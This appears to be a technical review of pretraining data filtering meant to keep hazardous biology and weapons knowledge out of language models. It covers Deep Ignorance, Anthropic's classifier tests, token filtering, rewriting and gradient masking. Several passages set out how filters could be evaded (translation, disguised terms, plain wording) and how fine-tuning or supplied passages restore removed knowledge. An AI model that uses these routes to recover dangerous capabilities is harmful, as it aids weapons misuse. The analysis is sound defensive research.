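A model can do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing much biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw the answer options without the questions.

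O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two cleaner tests. For the first, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. The second is a cloze test of 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the four options together. The team calculates a score for each option separately:

score(*a*) = (1/*N*) × the sum of log *p*(*a*ᵢ | the question and the earlier tokens of *a*)

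Here *a* is a possible answer, *N* is its length in tokens, and *p* is the probability that the model gives to its *i*-th token. The highest-scoring answer counts as the model's answer. Dividing by *N* keeps short answers from scoring higher just because they are short.

### What the filtered models knew

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on both cleaned tests and the average score on four tests of general ability. Guessing gives about 25% on the cleaned tests.

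| | Multiple choice | Cloze | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

All three filtered models scored close to chance on the cloze test, but on the multiple-choice test they kept about half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. With only 868 questions, luck could shift a score by a couple of points, so the differences between the three filters mean little.

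The remaining multiple-choice advantage could come from knowledge that passed the filter or from guessing strategies that still worked on the cleaned questions. One failed experiment suggests that guessing plays a part. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazard-related papers with false information, then mixed the rewritten papers into the late-stage training of filtered models. They expected scores to fall, but the scores often rose. The models probably didn't learn correct biology from these texts, so the team suspects that familiarity with biological language made them better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

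The model filtered with both stages throughout was trained partly on documents from the main corpus that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared, but it scored almost the same as the other filtered models. The classifier therefore probably let through little of the knowledge that the tests measure. This evidence is indirect, and it doesn't cover documents that passed the blocklist, because the classifier never scored them.

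O'Brien and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that the filters' recall was high enough, which is reasonable for the knowledge in WMDP-Bio. But the questions and the blocklist come from the same collection of papers, so the tests concentrate on knowledge that the blocklist is especially good at catching. A filter could produce low scores and still miss hazardous material on other subjects or in other wording.

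General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The other three tests average 59.0 without a filter and 59.2 with the weak one. It is less clear how much useful medical knowledge the models lost, because the team's separate biology score leaves out virology and medical genetics, which overlap with WMDP-Bio.

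### What prompts could recover

The team also tried two kinds of adversarial prompt. One began with 16 other questions and their correct answers. The other began with a string of characters that a program had adjusted over 20 steps to make correct answers more likely.

Deep Ignorance compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its internal activity is disrupted when it resembles the model's response to hazardous text. Filtering protected better than circuit breaking against prompts containing the optimised string, on average, but worse against prompts containing the 16 examples. Under both kinds of prompt, filtered models still did worse on hazardous biology than the unfiltered model, especially on the cloze test. Combining the two methods protected better against the 16 examples than filtering alone.

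These results are quite different from those of Gupta and colleagues, who used adversarial prompts to recover most of the facts they had tried to make a model forget. Prompts can recover little if the model never learned the facts. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, facts and measures of success.

Both tests also used fairly simple prompts. These were benchmark questions in English, without long conversations, translated questions or chains of smaller questions leading up to the answer. Failure to recover a fact in these tests doesn't prove that it was absent. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such attacks can only give a lower limit on what a more capable attacker could achieve.

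### When the prompt contains the information

Filtering gave almost no protection when the prompt contained the missing information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 new multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of hazard-related papers, each meant to be difficult for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract. Filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but when given them did nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

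This test measures reading comprehension more than biology. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account of the project, compares the test to a search tool that always finds the right page and returns no misleading results. Real searches would be less helpful. Even so, the result shows that the filtered models could still understand and apply this kind of text. They could use it if a search tool found it, or if a user pasted in a document that the filter had removed from training.

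Adding circuit breaking to filtering made the models much worse at answering, even with the abstract in the prompt. But fine-tuning can easily undo circuit breaking in open-weight models.

EleutherAI also suggests that a company could make use of this weakness if it runs the model on its own servers. The company could filter hazardous biology from the training data, then give trusted researchers access to a database of the missing information. The model could use the database when working for them but would lack that information when answering anyone else.

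### Fine-tuning the knowledge back in

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so the team tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on the hazard-related papers for up to 10,000 steps (about 305 million tokens). The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. Models protected only by circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of this training.

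Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also undid circuit breaking, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores. This is good evidence that filtering had kept knowledge out of the models, because unrelated training could have brought back knowledge that was merely suppressed, as it did with circuit breaking.

The limit of 10,000 steps offers little reassurance, because someone who can afford that much fine-tuning can probably afford more. The 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of the number used to train the models, and each fine-tuning run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. O'Brien and colleagues argue that suitable text may be harder to obtain than computing time, noting that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That sum probably overstates the difficulty, because it includes the expert-written questions, and the papers came from a public database.

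A later version of the paper, presented at the ICLR conference (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2026), includes a test more directly relevant to missed documents. The team fine-tuned models on 80,000 of the late-stage documents that the classifier had rated most likely to be hazard-related. This raised scores less than training on the same amount of text from the benchmark's own papers, so such documents seem to teach less of what WMDP-Bio tests.

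Missing 80,000 documents could still do harm. Fine-tuning a finished model on documents is different from including them in pretraining, and a few documents with unusually useful details might matter more than thousands of general papers. The team could measure the effect by putting known numbers of removed documents back into the corpus and training a new model each time.

No defence withstood the two attacks combined. When the team fine-tuned a model on the papers and also supplied the relevant passage in the prompt, the model answered well even if they had used both filtering and circuit breaking.

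### Facts and tendencies

These results seem to conflict with the 4chan experiment of Li and colleagues, in which adding toxic text made a model easier to steer away from toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of what the filter is meant to prevent. A precise scientific fact appears in relatively few documents, and a model that never sees them cannot easily work it out. Rudeness and willingness to help with a harmful request need no special knowledge, so a model can pick them up from many kinds of text.

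Deep Ignorance reports some support for this explanation from two smaller models from another project, Safety Pretraining. A prompt full of examples more easily led the model trained on data filtered to remove harmful text into giving harmful answers. The explanation is still a hypothesis, since the biology and toxicity experiments used different models, filters and tests. It also applies best to isolated facts. A more capable model might reconstruct some missing knowledge from general biology and chemistry, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model is too weak to show how often that would happen.

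### Documents that never reach the classifier

A document with fewer than two listed terms passes the first stage however dangerous its contents, and the classifier never scores it. The classifier can correct the blocklist's false alarms, but it can't recover anything the blocklist misses. The recall of the two stages together can therefore never be higher than the blocklist's:

overall recall = recall of the blocklist × recall of the classifier on what the blocklist flags

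A document could avoid the listed terms by being in another language, explaining a procedure in everyday words, or covering a subject missing from the 15,231 papers. Someone could also disguise the terms deliberately. This weakness is an inference from the design. O'Brien and colleagues discuss limitations including the models' size, the multiple-choice tests and the use of information in prompts, but they mention no test of disguised or translated documents. DCLM is an English corpus, so it contained little foreign-language text that could get past the filter.

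Small changes to a document's wording are unlikely to matter. Suppose a scanned paper uses ten different listed terms and scanning errors damage each one with a probability of 50%, independently of the others. The chance that fewer than two survive is

0.5¹⁰ + 10 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 1%

so the classifier would still receive about 99% of such papers. A short page with only two or three listed terms has much less margin.

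Exact matching can also fail when the text is not disguised. A sample of 100 terms from the blocklist includes "haemophagocytic lymphohistocytosis", a misspelling of the name of an immune disorder. Unless the full list also contains the correct spelling, it would not match the disorder's name in most papers. Knowledge of this disorder is not dangerous, but a similar misspelling could affect any long technical term on the list.

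Translation changes most of the words, so it is more likely to get a paper past the list. Some terms would stay the same, because scientists writing in German or Spanish use the same Latin names for species and many of the same abbreviations. The list would probably catch more papers in those languages than in languages with other scripts, where writers may spell such names differently. The experiments on transfer between languages suggest that a multilingual model might use some of the contents of a missed German paper to answer questions in English.

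Even if a foreign-language document contains enough listed terms, the classifier may misclassify it. O'Brien and colleagues trained the classifier only on English text, which they suggest may explain some of its false alarms on translation exercises, such as an English-to-French one that mentioned drought monitoring. These false alarms don't show whether the classifier would flag a hazardous paper in French.

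A developer could measure part of the problem without training a language model. They could translate the 2,444 papers that the team had set aside for testing into several languages, rewrite them in plain English without technical vocabulary, and count how many of each version still contain two listed terms. To find misses that occur naturally, they could have a large model label a random sample of the web pages that the blocklist passed. If only 80,000 of the 375 million documents that passed are hazard-related, a sample of 10,000 would contain about two, so a precise estimate would need a much larger sample. A sample of 10,000 would still be enough to reveal a problem ten or twenty times as large.

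The developer could also drop the first stage and run the classifier on every document. Filtering would then no longer depend on listed terms, but the developer would still need to train the classifier on other languages and plainer wording. If the computation per document stayed the same, filtering would take about 3.5% as much computation as training these models, instead of 0.83%. The true figure might be lower, because documents with two listed terms are probably longer than average. The percentage would also be lower for a larger model trained on the same corpus, because the amount of text to filter would stay the same.

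### O'Brien's later warning

Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work, has since warned against relying on filtering alone for open-weight models. He worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution even though people can fine-tune a model on the missing information or put it in a prompt. He also thinks his paper may have given too favourable a picture. It reported these weaknesses, but he now believes it should have emphasised more strongly that filtering is insufficient for models that anyone can modify.

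O'Brien has also changed his mind about one of the paper's arguments. In 2025, he and his colleagues reasoned that a model with a search tool would offer an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could use the search tool directly. By autumn 2026, he thought this reasoning was too closely tied to the chatbots of the time. He points out that he knows how to program but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. An attacker who can find the right papers might also gain a lot from a model that can understand and apply them, even if its developer had removed all of those papers from the training data.

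## Anthropic's comparison of filters for weapons-related text

At about the same time as Deep Ignorance, Anthropic ran a classifier over a whole pretraining corpus without first screening the text with a blocklist. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared five kinds of classifier for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, then pretrained models with and without the flagged text. The filter they chose reduced a model's small advantage over guessing on weapons-related questions by about a third. Adding the classifier that had scored highest beforehand made the filter worse.

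### Five ways to find the text

Two of the methods use a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class.

The prompted classifier is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model that reads each document along with the rules and flags documents that break them. The team also tried a second set of rules covering a different aspect of CBRN weapons. The fine-tuned classifier is a much smaller model trained on examples labelled harmful or harmless.

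Renaming a substance should affect the prompted classifier least, because a large model can recognize many synonyms, trade names and foreign words for it. The classifier could still miss a page if the rules don't describe what makes the page dangerous. The fine-tuned classifier also uses context, but it was trained on a limited set of examples and may fail on text phrased differently.

The FastText classifier, which counts word pairs as well as single words, is weaker on unfamiliar names because it has no useful entry for them, and weaker on paraphrases because they change most of the word pairs.

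For named-entity matching, the team listed names that warrant caution and scored each document by the number of matches relative to its length. This tends to give short texts higher scores. A 100-word news item that mentions a nerve agent by name twice scores 2%, while a 5,000-word paper that uses the name ten times and otherwise writes "the agent" scores 0.2%. A page that refers to the agent only by an unlisted code name, and contains no other listed names, scores zero.

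### Held-out loss

The fifth method, held-out loss, compares how well two language models predict a page. One is an ordinary model. The team made the other, which they call a canary model, either by fine-tuning a model on harmful documents or by putting such documents in its prompt. If the canary model predicts a page much better than the ordinary model does, the page probably resembles the harmful documents. The comparison can be written as

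score(*d*) = log(perplexity of *d* for the ordinary model / perplexity of *d* for the canary model)

Suppose a page on nerve agents has a perplexity of 12 under the ordinary model and 8 under the canary model. Its score is log(12/8), or about 0.41. A cooking recipe with perplexities of 12 and 12.5 scores about −0.04, so a threshold of 0.2 would separate the two pages.

Jansen and colleagues, by contrast, used only one model and flagged any page it predicted well. Some harmless text, such as a standard cookie notice, is easy for any model to predict. Dividing one model's perplexity by another's cancels much of what makes a text easy or hard for both.

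This should also limit the effect of altered spelling. Both models predict a disguised name about equally poorly, so it adds little to the score, but the undisguised words around it still contribute. If the names had supplied half of the canary model's advantage, disguising all of them would cut the score from 0.41 to about 0.2, at the threshold. Translation could have a larger effect, since a canary model trained only on English examples may predict a German protocol hardly better than the ordinary model.

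Chen and colleagues report no tests on disguised or foreign text, so all these weaknesses are inferences from how the methods work.

### A test made of synthetic documents

The team had no labelled documents for testing the classifiers, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. A version of the same model that doesn't refuse requests produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP.

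The prompted classifier did best on these documents, with an F1 of 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. The team left named-entity matching out of this comparison because its list covers only some kinds of harm.

The test may have favoured the prompted classifier, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote the documents and judged them. The test was also much easier than filtering the web. Each document answers a science question in a language model's clean prose, whereas a web crawl contains scanned papers, news reports and forum threads that drift between subjects. Because the harmful and harmless documents came from different question sets, a classifier could do well just by learning which subjects belong to which set.

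### Why the better classifier made a worse filter

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team scanned everything with the fine-tuned classifier and tried two additions. One used named-entity matching to flag documents in parallel. The other used the prompted classifier as a second step, presumably to recheck what the fine-tuned classifier had flagged. To test each filter, the team trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, one model on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text.

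Named-entity matching did not consistently improve the balance between removing harmful knowledge and keeping useful science. Chen and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned classifier already caught much of the text containing the listed names. This result doesn't show whether the classifier catches pages that disguise those names, because matching against the list would miss them.

Adding the prompted classifier created a two-step filter, but models trained on the text it kept scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than models trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifier's high F1 did not carry over because real web pages differ from the synthetic documents. They add that a prompt may not capture a nuanced definition of harm, which a fine-tuned model can learn from labelled examples.

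The difference between synthetic and real pages probably isn't the whole explanation. Anthropic trained its earlier constitutional classifiers on synthetic examples. If the fine-tuned classifier was also trained on such examples, it went through the same shift to real pages and still performed better than the prompted classifier. The prompted classifier may have judged pages of background science to be harmless. A rule against helping people make weapons doesn't obviously cover a virology lecture, but WMDP's questions test that kind of material.

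If the filter let such pages through, that would explain why it failed to lower the score, but not why the score rose. The increase was slight and may be due to chance. The team also added documents from a larger pool to keep the two datasets the same size. If the filter removed few relevant pages and the added documents happened to contain more science, that could have raised the score.

A classifier that does better than others on clean English documents can lose that advantage on ordinary web pages, so its F1 on the clean documents is an even less reliable guide to how it will handle a misspelt chemical name or a protocol in Russian. Translating the synthetic documents would test the change of language, but the translations would still be tidy answers to known questions. A realistic test would need web pages labelled by people who read the language and know the science.

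The order of the two steps has the same drawback as in Deep Ignorance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is probably better than the small classifier at recognising an altered name, but if it only rechecks flagged pages, it never checks a disguised page that the classifier missed.

The team also read samples of the flagged text and found that the samples matched the information it wanted to remove, which supports the filter's precision. The team describes no similar check of the documents the filter kept, so there is no estimate of how many harmful ones it missed.

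### A third of a small margin

Chen and colleagues chose the fine-tuned classifier alone. The table shows their main result for a medium-sized model, on questions where guessing gives 25%.

| | No filter | With filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 33.7% | 30.8% | 2.9 points |
| Advantage over guessing | 8.7 points | 5.8 points | 33% |
| Answers known, if the model guesses the rest | 11.6% | 7.7% | 33% |

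The 33% in Anthropic's announcement is 2.9 divided by 8.7. The last row assumes that a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the others at random:

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

On that assumption, the unfiltered model has learned the answers to 116 of every 1,000 questions, and the filtered model has learned 77. The filter removed 39 of the 116 answers, or about a third.

Each accuracy figure has a margin of 0.4 points. If these margins are independent standard errors, the drop of 2.9 points is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the reduction is less certain and could be from about 22% to 44%.

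Chance is also a doubtful baseline, because choosing the longest answer does much better than chance on WMDP's biology questions. Some of the remaining 5.8 points may come from guessing strategies. If so, the filter removed more than a third of the actual knowledge. On a test with many of the guessable questions removed, the Deep Ignorance filters removed 42% to 50% of the advantage over chance.

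The filter caused no significant drop on MMLU, code or prose, and the results for mathematics were noisy. When the team made the filter more aggressive, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology. They chose a threshold of 0.939, and if scores run from 0 to 1, the filter removed only documents that the classifier scored as almost certainly harmful, the opposite of the choice in Deep Ignorance. A disguise that lowered a page's score from 0.99 to 0.90 would then keep the page in the corpus.

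Chen and colleagues did not test fine-tuning attacks or try to recover the knowledge through prompts, leaving both to future work. The 30.8% therefore measures the model's performance on a standard test, not what a determined user could get from it.

### Later doubts at Anthropic

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, later explained in a post on X why the company had decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that removing only text directly related to such weapons had relatively small effects on what models could do, and that broader filtering had mixed results. He thought an effective filter would probably have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to matter less as models use tools to do their own research.

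Wei's account is consistent with a drop of 2.9 points. But he gave no figures, model sizes or descriptions of the filters, so it is unclear whether he meant the published experiment or later ones. He was also predicting, rather than measuring, how much scientific text would have to be removed.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. It also warns that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

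O'Brien and colleagues found a larger effect, possibly because their blocklist also removed much ordinary biology text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities more effectively when developers apply it to broad domains of knowledge than when they apply it to narrower behaviours.

### Working out a fact from scattered hints

A narrow filter may have little effect because a model can sometimes infer a removed fact from the text that remains. For example, a factory's documents might refer to a solvent only by a code name. One page gives its boiling point, another describes its smell, and a third lists the plastics it dissolves. Training on all three pages may make the model's representation of the code name resemble its representation of acetone. The model could then answer "acetone" when asked what the code name means, even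 though no document says so and none of the pages is in the prompt. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning.

A filter that scores one document at a time can't prevent such an inference, because each page is harmless on its own.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite work suggesting that models are surprisingly good at this kind of inference, including experiments by Treutlein and colleagues in 2024 and Hu and colleagues in 2025. Casper and colleagues leave open whether dangerous capabilities can arise in practice from text that a filter has approved. They also ask how much innocuous text this would take, of what quality, and how the answer changes with model size.

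Identifying a solvent from three properties is much easier than reconstructing a long laboratory procedure, where many details don't follow from general knowledge. The small effects that Wei described could also have a simpler cause, such as harmful pages that the filters missed. Chen and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations because they didn't measure what remained in the corpus.

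### What other developers disclose

Casper and colleagues looked for safety measures in the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight language models, each from a different organisation. Six of the reports mention selecting training data for safety. The reports for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 cover it in one to three sentences, and those for OpenAI's gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano and Microsoft's Phi-4 cover it in a paragraph. IBM's report on Granite 3.3 has a dedicated section. Some of these passages concern later stages of training rather than pretraining. The other four reports, including those for DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5, don't mention it, though the developers may still have filtered their data.

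In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI complained about this lack of detail. She said companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources to filter their data this way but are "incredibly secretive" about what they do. Anthropic published its experiment five days after the article appeared.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI trained gpt-oss using the CBRN filters from its earlier GPT-4o model and also cut several biology datasets by about half. To see whether this had worked, they trained gpt-oss and o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without the same cut, to stop refusing requests, then compared them on biology tests. The two models did about equally well, and Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

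Casper and colleagues cite this as an example of ineffective filtering, but the comparison mainly tests the effect of halving the biology data. If 100 documents contain a fact, halving the data leaves about 50 of them, which may be plenty for a model to learn it. A filter that removed nearly all of them could have a very different effect. To measure what the CBRN filters did, OpenAI would have to compare gpt-oss with the same model trained without them.

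Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent example, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The company filtered out sexual and other "not safe for work" content and removed or redacted personal data. It plans to add detection tailored to individual harms, so it apparently did not filter Beam's training data specifically for weapons-related text.

The rest of Beam's pipeline favours technical writing. Science, engineering and mathematics text makes up 24% of the 23.8 trillion training tokens, and each piece was used about twice on average. Reflection also avoided a standard set of quality rules because they would have removed 80% to 88% of the science, code and mathematics web text it kept. Any hazardous papers among these documents would also have been more likely to stay in.

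Beam correctly answered 52% of 107 questions about practical virology, compared with 21.1% for human experts, and tied for third among 13 open models. Reflection rates Beam's biological risk as "limited", meaning the model does not materially add to the risk from comparable open-weight models. Without a second model trained on filtered text, there is no way to tell how much a weapons filter would have lowered the virology score.

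Non-English web text makes up 5% of Beam's training tokens, or about 1.2 trillion. Reflection identified the languages with GlotLID and adapted its quality filters to them, but in describing its safety filters, it doesn't say which languages they cover.

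## Alternatives to deleting whole documents

Most of the filters described so far either keep a document or delete all of it, although Dolma's filter deletes single sentences. Deleting a whole document also removes the harmless text around a harmful passage, and if the filter misses a document, a model can learn from all of it. Researchers have tried hiding individual words from the model, rewriting harmful pages, and confining what the model learns from them to parameters that the developer can later delete. All of these methods rely on labels from a classifier. Tests of how label errors affect them mostly used random errors, but disguised or non-English text would probably cause the same errors repeatedly.

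### Hiding individual words

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models without losing biology. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous abilities because the models they could train were too small to show those abilities.

The researchers labelled individual tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features. They ran it on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Claude models then described each feature in words and picked out about 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so it could cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

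The team then trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens and ran it on the whole corpus. The classifier combines a left-to-right language model with a right-to-left one, so its score for "virus" can depend on whether the words on either side concern illness or computers. On web pages, its F1 was 0.89, measured against the autoencoder's labels.

Rathi and Radford tested two ways of treating flagged tokens. Loss masking leaves them in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them:

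loss = −(the sum of *m*ᵢ × log *p*(*w*ᵢ | the tokens before it))

Here *m*ᵢ is 0 if token *w*ᵢ is flagged and 1 if it isn't. The model still reads the flagged tokens when it predicts later ones, so it may learn something about them. Removal also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, which hides the token completely but leaves gaps in sentences.

The team first compared token filtering with document filtering on models of 521 million parameters, using thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of the text. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to biology. They then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and calculated how much the filter had slowed learning:

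slowdown = compute used for the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

An unfiltered model could match the largest model trained with token removal on medical text using less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Matching the largest model trained with document filtering would take about 1/30 of the compute.

The exact size of the 7,000-fold slowdown is uncertain because it seems to lie outside the range the team tested. The team increased the training text in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The largest model would then have used about 870 times as much compute as the smallest. To get a figure of 7,000, the team must have extended the trend to unfiltered models much smaller than any it trained.

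Other tests also favour token filtering, though less strongly. Both kinds of filter brought the 1.8-billion-parameter models close to chance on two medical exams. In open-ended answers, the token-filtered models did much worse than the document-filtered one, and one answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Token removal was also the hardest to undo. Restoring ordinary performance by fine-tuning on medical text took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning with RMU, compared with only 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

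Token removal also made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions. The token-filtered model refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same refusal training, and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

This seems to contradict the earlier finding that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising it. Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model can recognise medical text as material it was never trained on, whereas abuse mostly uses familiar words in a hostile context. In support, they found that filtered models had trouble telling neurology text from infectious disease text, since both were unfamiliar. The advantage may therefore not extend to filters for toxic text.

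### When the token labels are wrong

To measure the effect of label errors, the team flipped some of the classifier's labels at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the result. The classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder on 11% of tokens. If a share *r* of the labels is flipped, the error rate becomes

error = 1 − 0.89(1 − *r*) − 0.11*r*

so flipping a tenth of them raises it from 11% to about 19%. Small increases from a low error rate made the filter much less effective. Once the labels were poor, further errors made less difference.

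Lowering the filtering threshold can compensate for a weak classifier by removing more text of every kind. In the team's tests, given enough training compute, this improved the tradeoff between removing medical knowledge and keeping general ability, but it made the models somewhat worse overall. Token classifiers also coped better than document classifiers with poor training labels. A larger token classifier trained on a weak one's labels outperformed the weak one, while a larger document classifier did worse than its weak counterpart.

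Randomly flipped labels are a poor model of the errors that disguise or translation causes. If one label in ten is wrong at random, the filter still hides most of the medical words on any given page. A classifier that can't read Russian might miss nearly every medical word on a Russian page, and lowering the threshold would help only if those words scored higher than ordinary Russian ones. Disguised spelling in an English page should cause fewer misses, because the classifier might still flag a misspelt drug name from the dose and symptoms around it. The noise test doesn't measure this.

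Models can also learn from short foreign-language passages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English pages, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in those pages. A document filter would have to delete each page to remove a sentence or two, while a token filter could remove just the French words, provided its classifier handled French.

### Rewriting harmful pages

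In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) kept the subjects of harmful web pages in the training data but changed how the text presented them. They first scored pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Mild swearing scored 1, for example, and hate speech or instructions for harmful acts scored 5. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and a small classifier each scored the text. The pipeline used the higher score, so a page counted as safe only if both gave it 0.

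Some models the team considered for scoring made strange mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B gave a page about robotic sunglasses a 4, citing self-harm and radiation, apparently because the page jokingly called the sun a ball of fire. A small Qwen model gave Christmas worksheets for young children a 3 for "illegal activity".

The team used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite pages scoring 1 to 3 as podcasts, textbook chapters, conversations between a parent and child, and other formats. One page offered a postcard of a lynching. In the new version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains racism. The team used pages scoring 4 or 5 as material for dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, then turned these dialogues into educational articles about the same moral points.

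The researchers also inserted copies of a warning marker at random places in unsafe text, totaling 5% of the text's length. A model trained this way can estimate how likely the marker is to come next. As the model writes, a search procedure repeatedly discards the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the marker.

The team trained models of 1.7 billion parameters, then taught them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After this, the models complied with almost none of the harmful requests in the tests, whichever data they had started with. Further training on school mathematics problems weakened the refusals, though the problems had nothing to do with safety. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after the mathematics training.

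| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All text, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only text scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Text scoring 0 and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education articles | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning markers | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the models more likely to comply. Maini and colleagues think that models trained without unsafe text don't learn how to respond to it. In the Deep Ignorance team's test of models from the same project, a prompt full of harmful examples misled the filtered model more easily, which fits this explanation. Adding the markers only after pretraining gave a success rate of about 30%, so their timing seems to matter. Average scores on general tests stayed close to 43% with or without the rewritten pages, refusals and moral articles.

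These figures measure how willing the model is to help with a harmful request, not whether it knows enough to do so. The refusal dialogues also train the model directly on the behaviour being tested. Their benefit is therefore weak evidence of what the model learned from harmful pages that the scoring missed.

Maini and colleagues did not train models with deliberately wrong scores, but their design suggests how scoring errors would affect a model. A coded insult that scores 0 goes into training unchanged and without a marker. The model could then learn that such wording does not lead to the marker, so the search procedure would not steer away from it. Wrongly flagging a harmless page loses less information than deleting it would, since much of the information survives in the rewritten version.

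Rewriting works better for toxic text than for hazardous knowledge. Llama's instructions were to keep the central ideas and make each sentence safe on its own. That can turn a racist page into a lesson about racism, but a dangerous procedure remains dangerous if the rewrite keeps the technical details. Openly harmful instructions should score 5 on the scale, which would turn them into refusals, but a neutrally worded research paper might score 0 and stay unchanged.

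### Confining a subject to removable parameters

A developer can also let a model learn from harmful text but store that learning in a small part of the network. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, do this by controlling gradients, the calculated changes to each parameter that would make the model's predictions more accurate. They reserve some parameters in every layer for the unwanted subject. In simplified form, each labelled harmful text and each unlabelled text changes the model as follows:

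change to reserved parameters = −*η* × gradient

change to all other parameters = −*η* × *m* × gradient

Here *η* sets the size of the step. For text labelled harmful, *m* is 0, so the whole model is used for the prediction but only the reserved parameters are updated. For unlabelled text, *m* is 1 and all parameters are updated. When a text is confidently labelled harmless, the program switches off the reserved parameters so that the others are trained to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

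A missed document counts as unlabelled, so training on it could change the whole network. Much of its effect may still go to the part reserved for the unwanted subject, a tendency researchers call absorption. Labelled examples have already made that part useful for predicting the subject, so similar text activates it strongly and changes it more, which leaves less for the other parameters to learn.

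Shilov and colleagues tested the method on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They treated Spanish as the unwanted subject and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each layer for it. To imitate a classifier's misses, they left a random share of the Spanish text unlabelled. For comparison, they also tested a filter that removed only the labelled Spanish.

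Even a few missed stories noticeably improved the filtered model's Spanish. With 1% missed, gradient masking left the model almost as bad at Spanish as one that had never seen the language. The team measured how much information escaped into the rest of the network with a ratio called leakage:

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens

With 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but kept only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% until more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. A filter's leakage is always 100%, because the whole model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. The table converts these rates into tokens.

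| Share of Spanish missed | Effective Spanish after filtering | Effective Spanish after masking |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.2 million tokens | up to 0.14 million |
| 20% | 144 million | 0.97 million |
| 40% | 288 million | up to 5.8 million |

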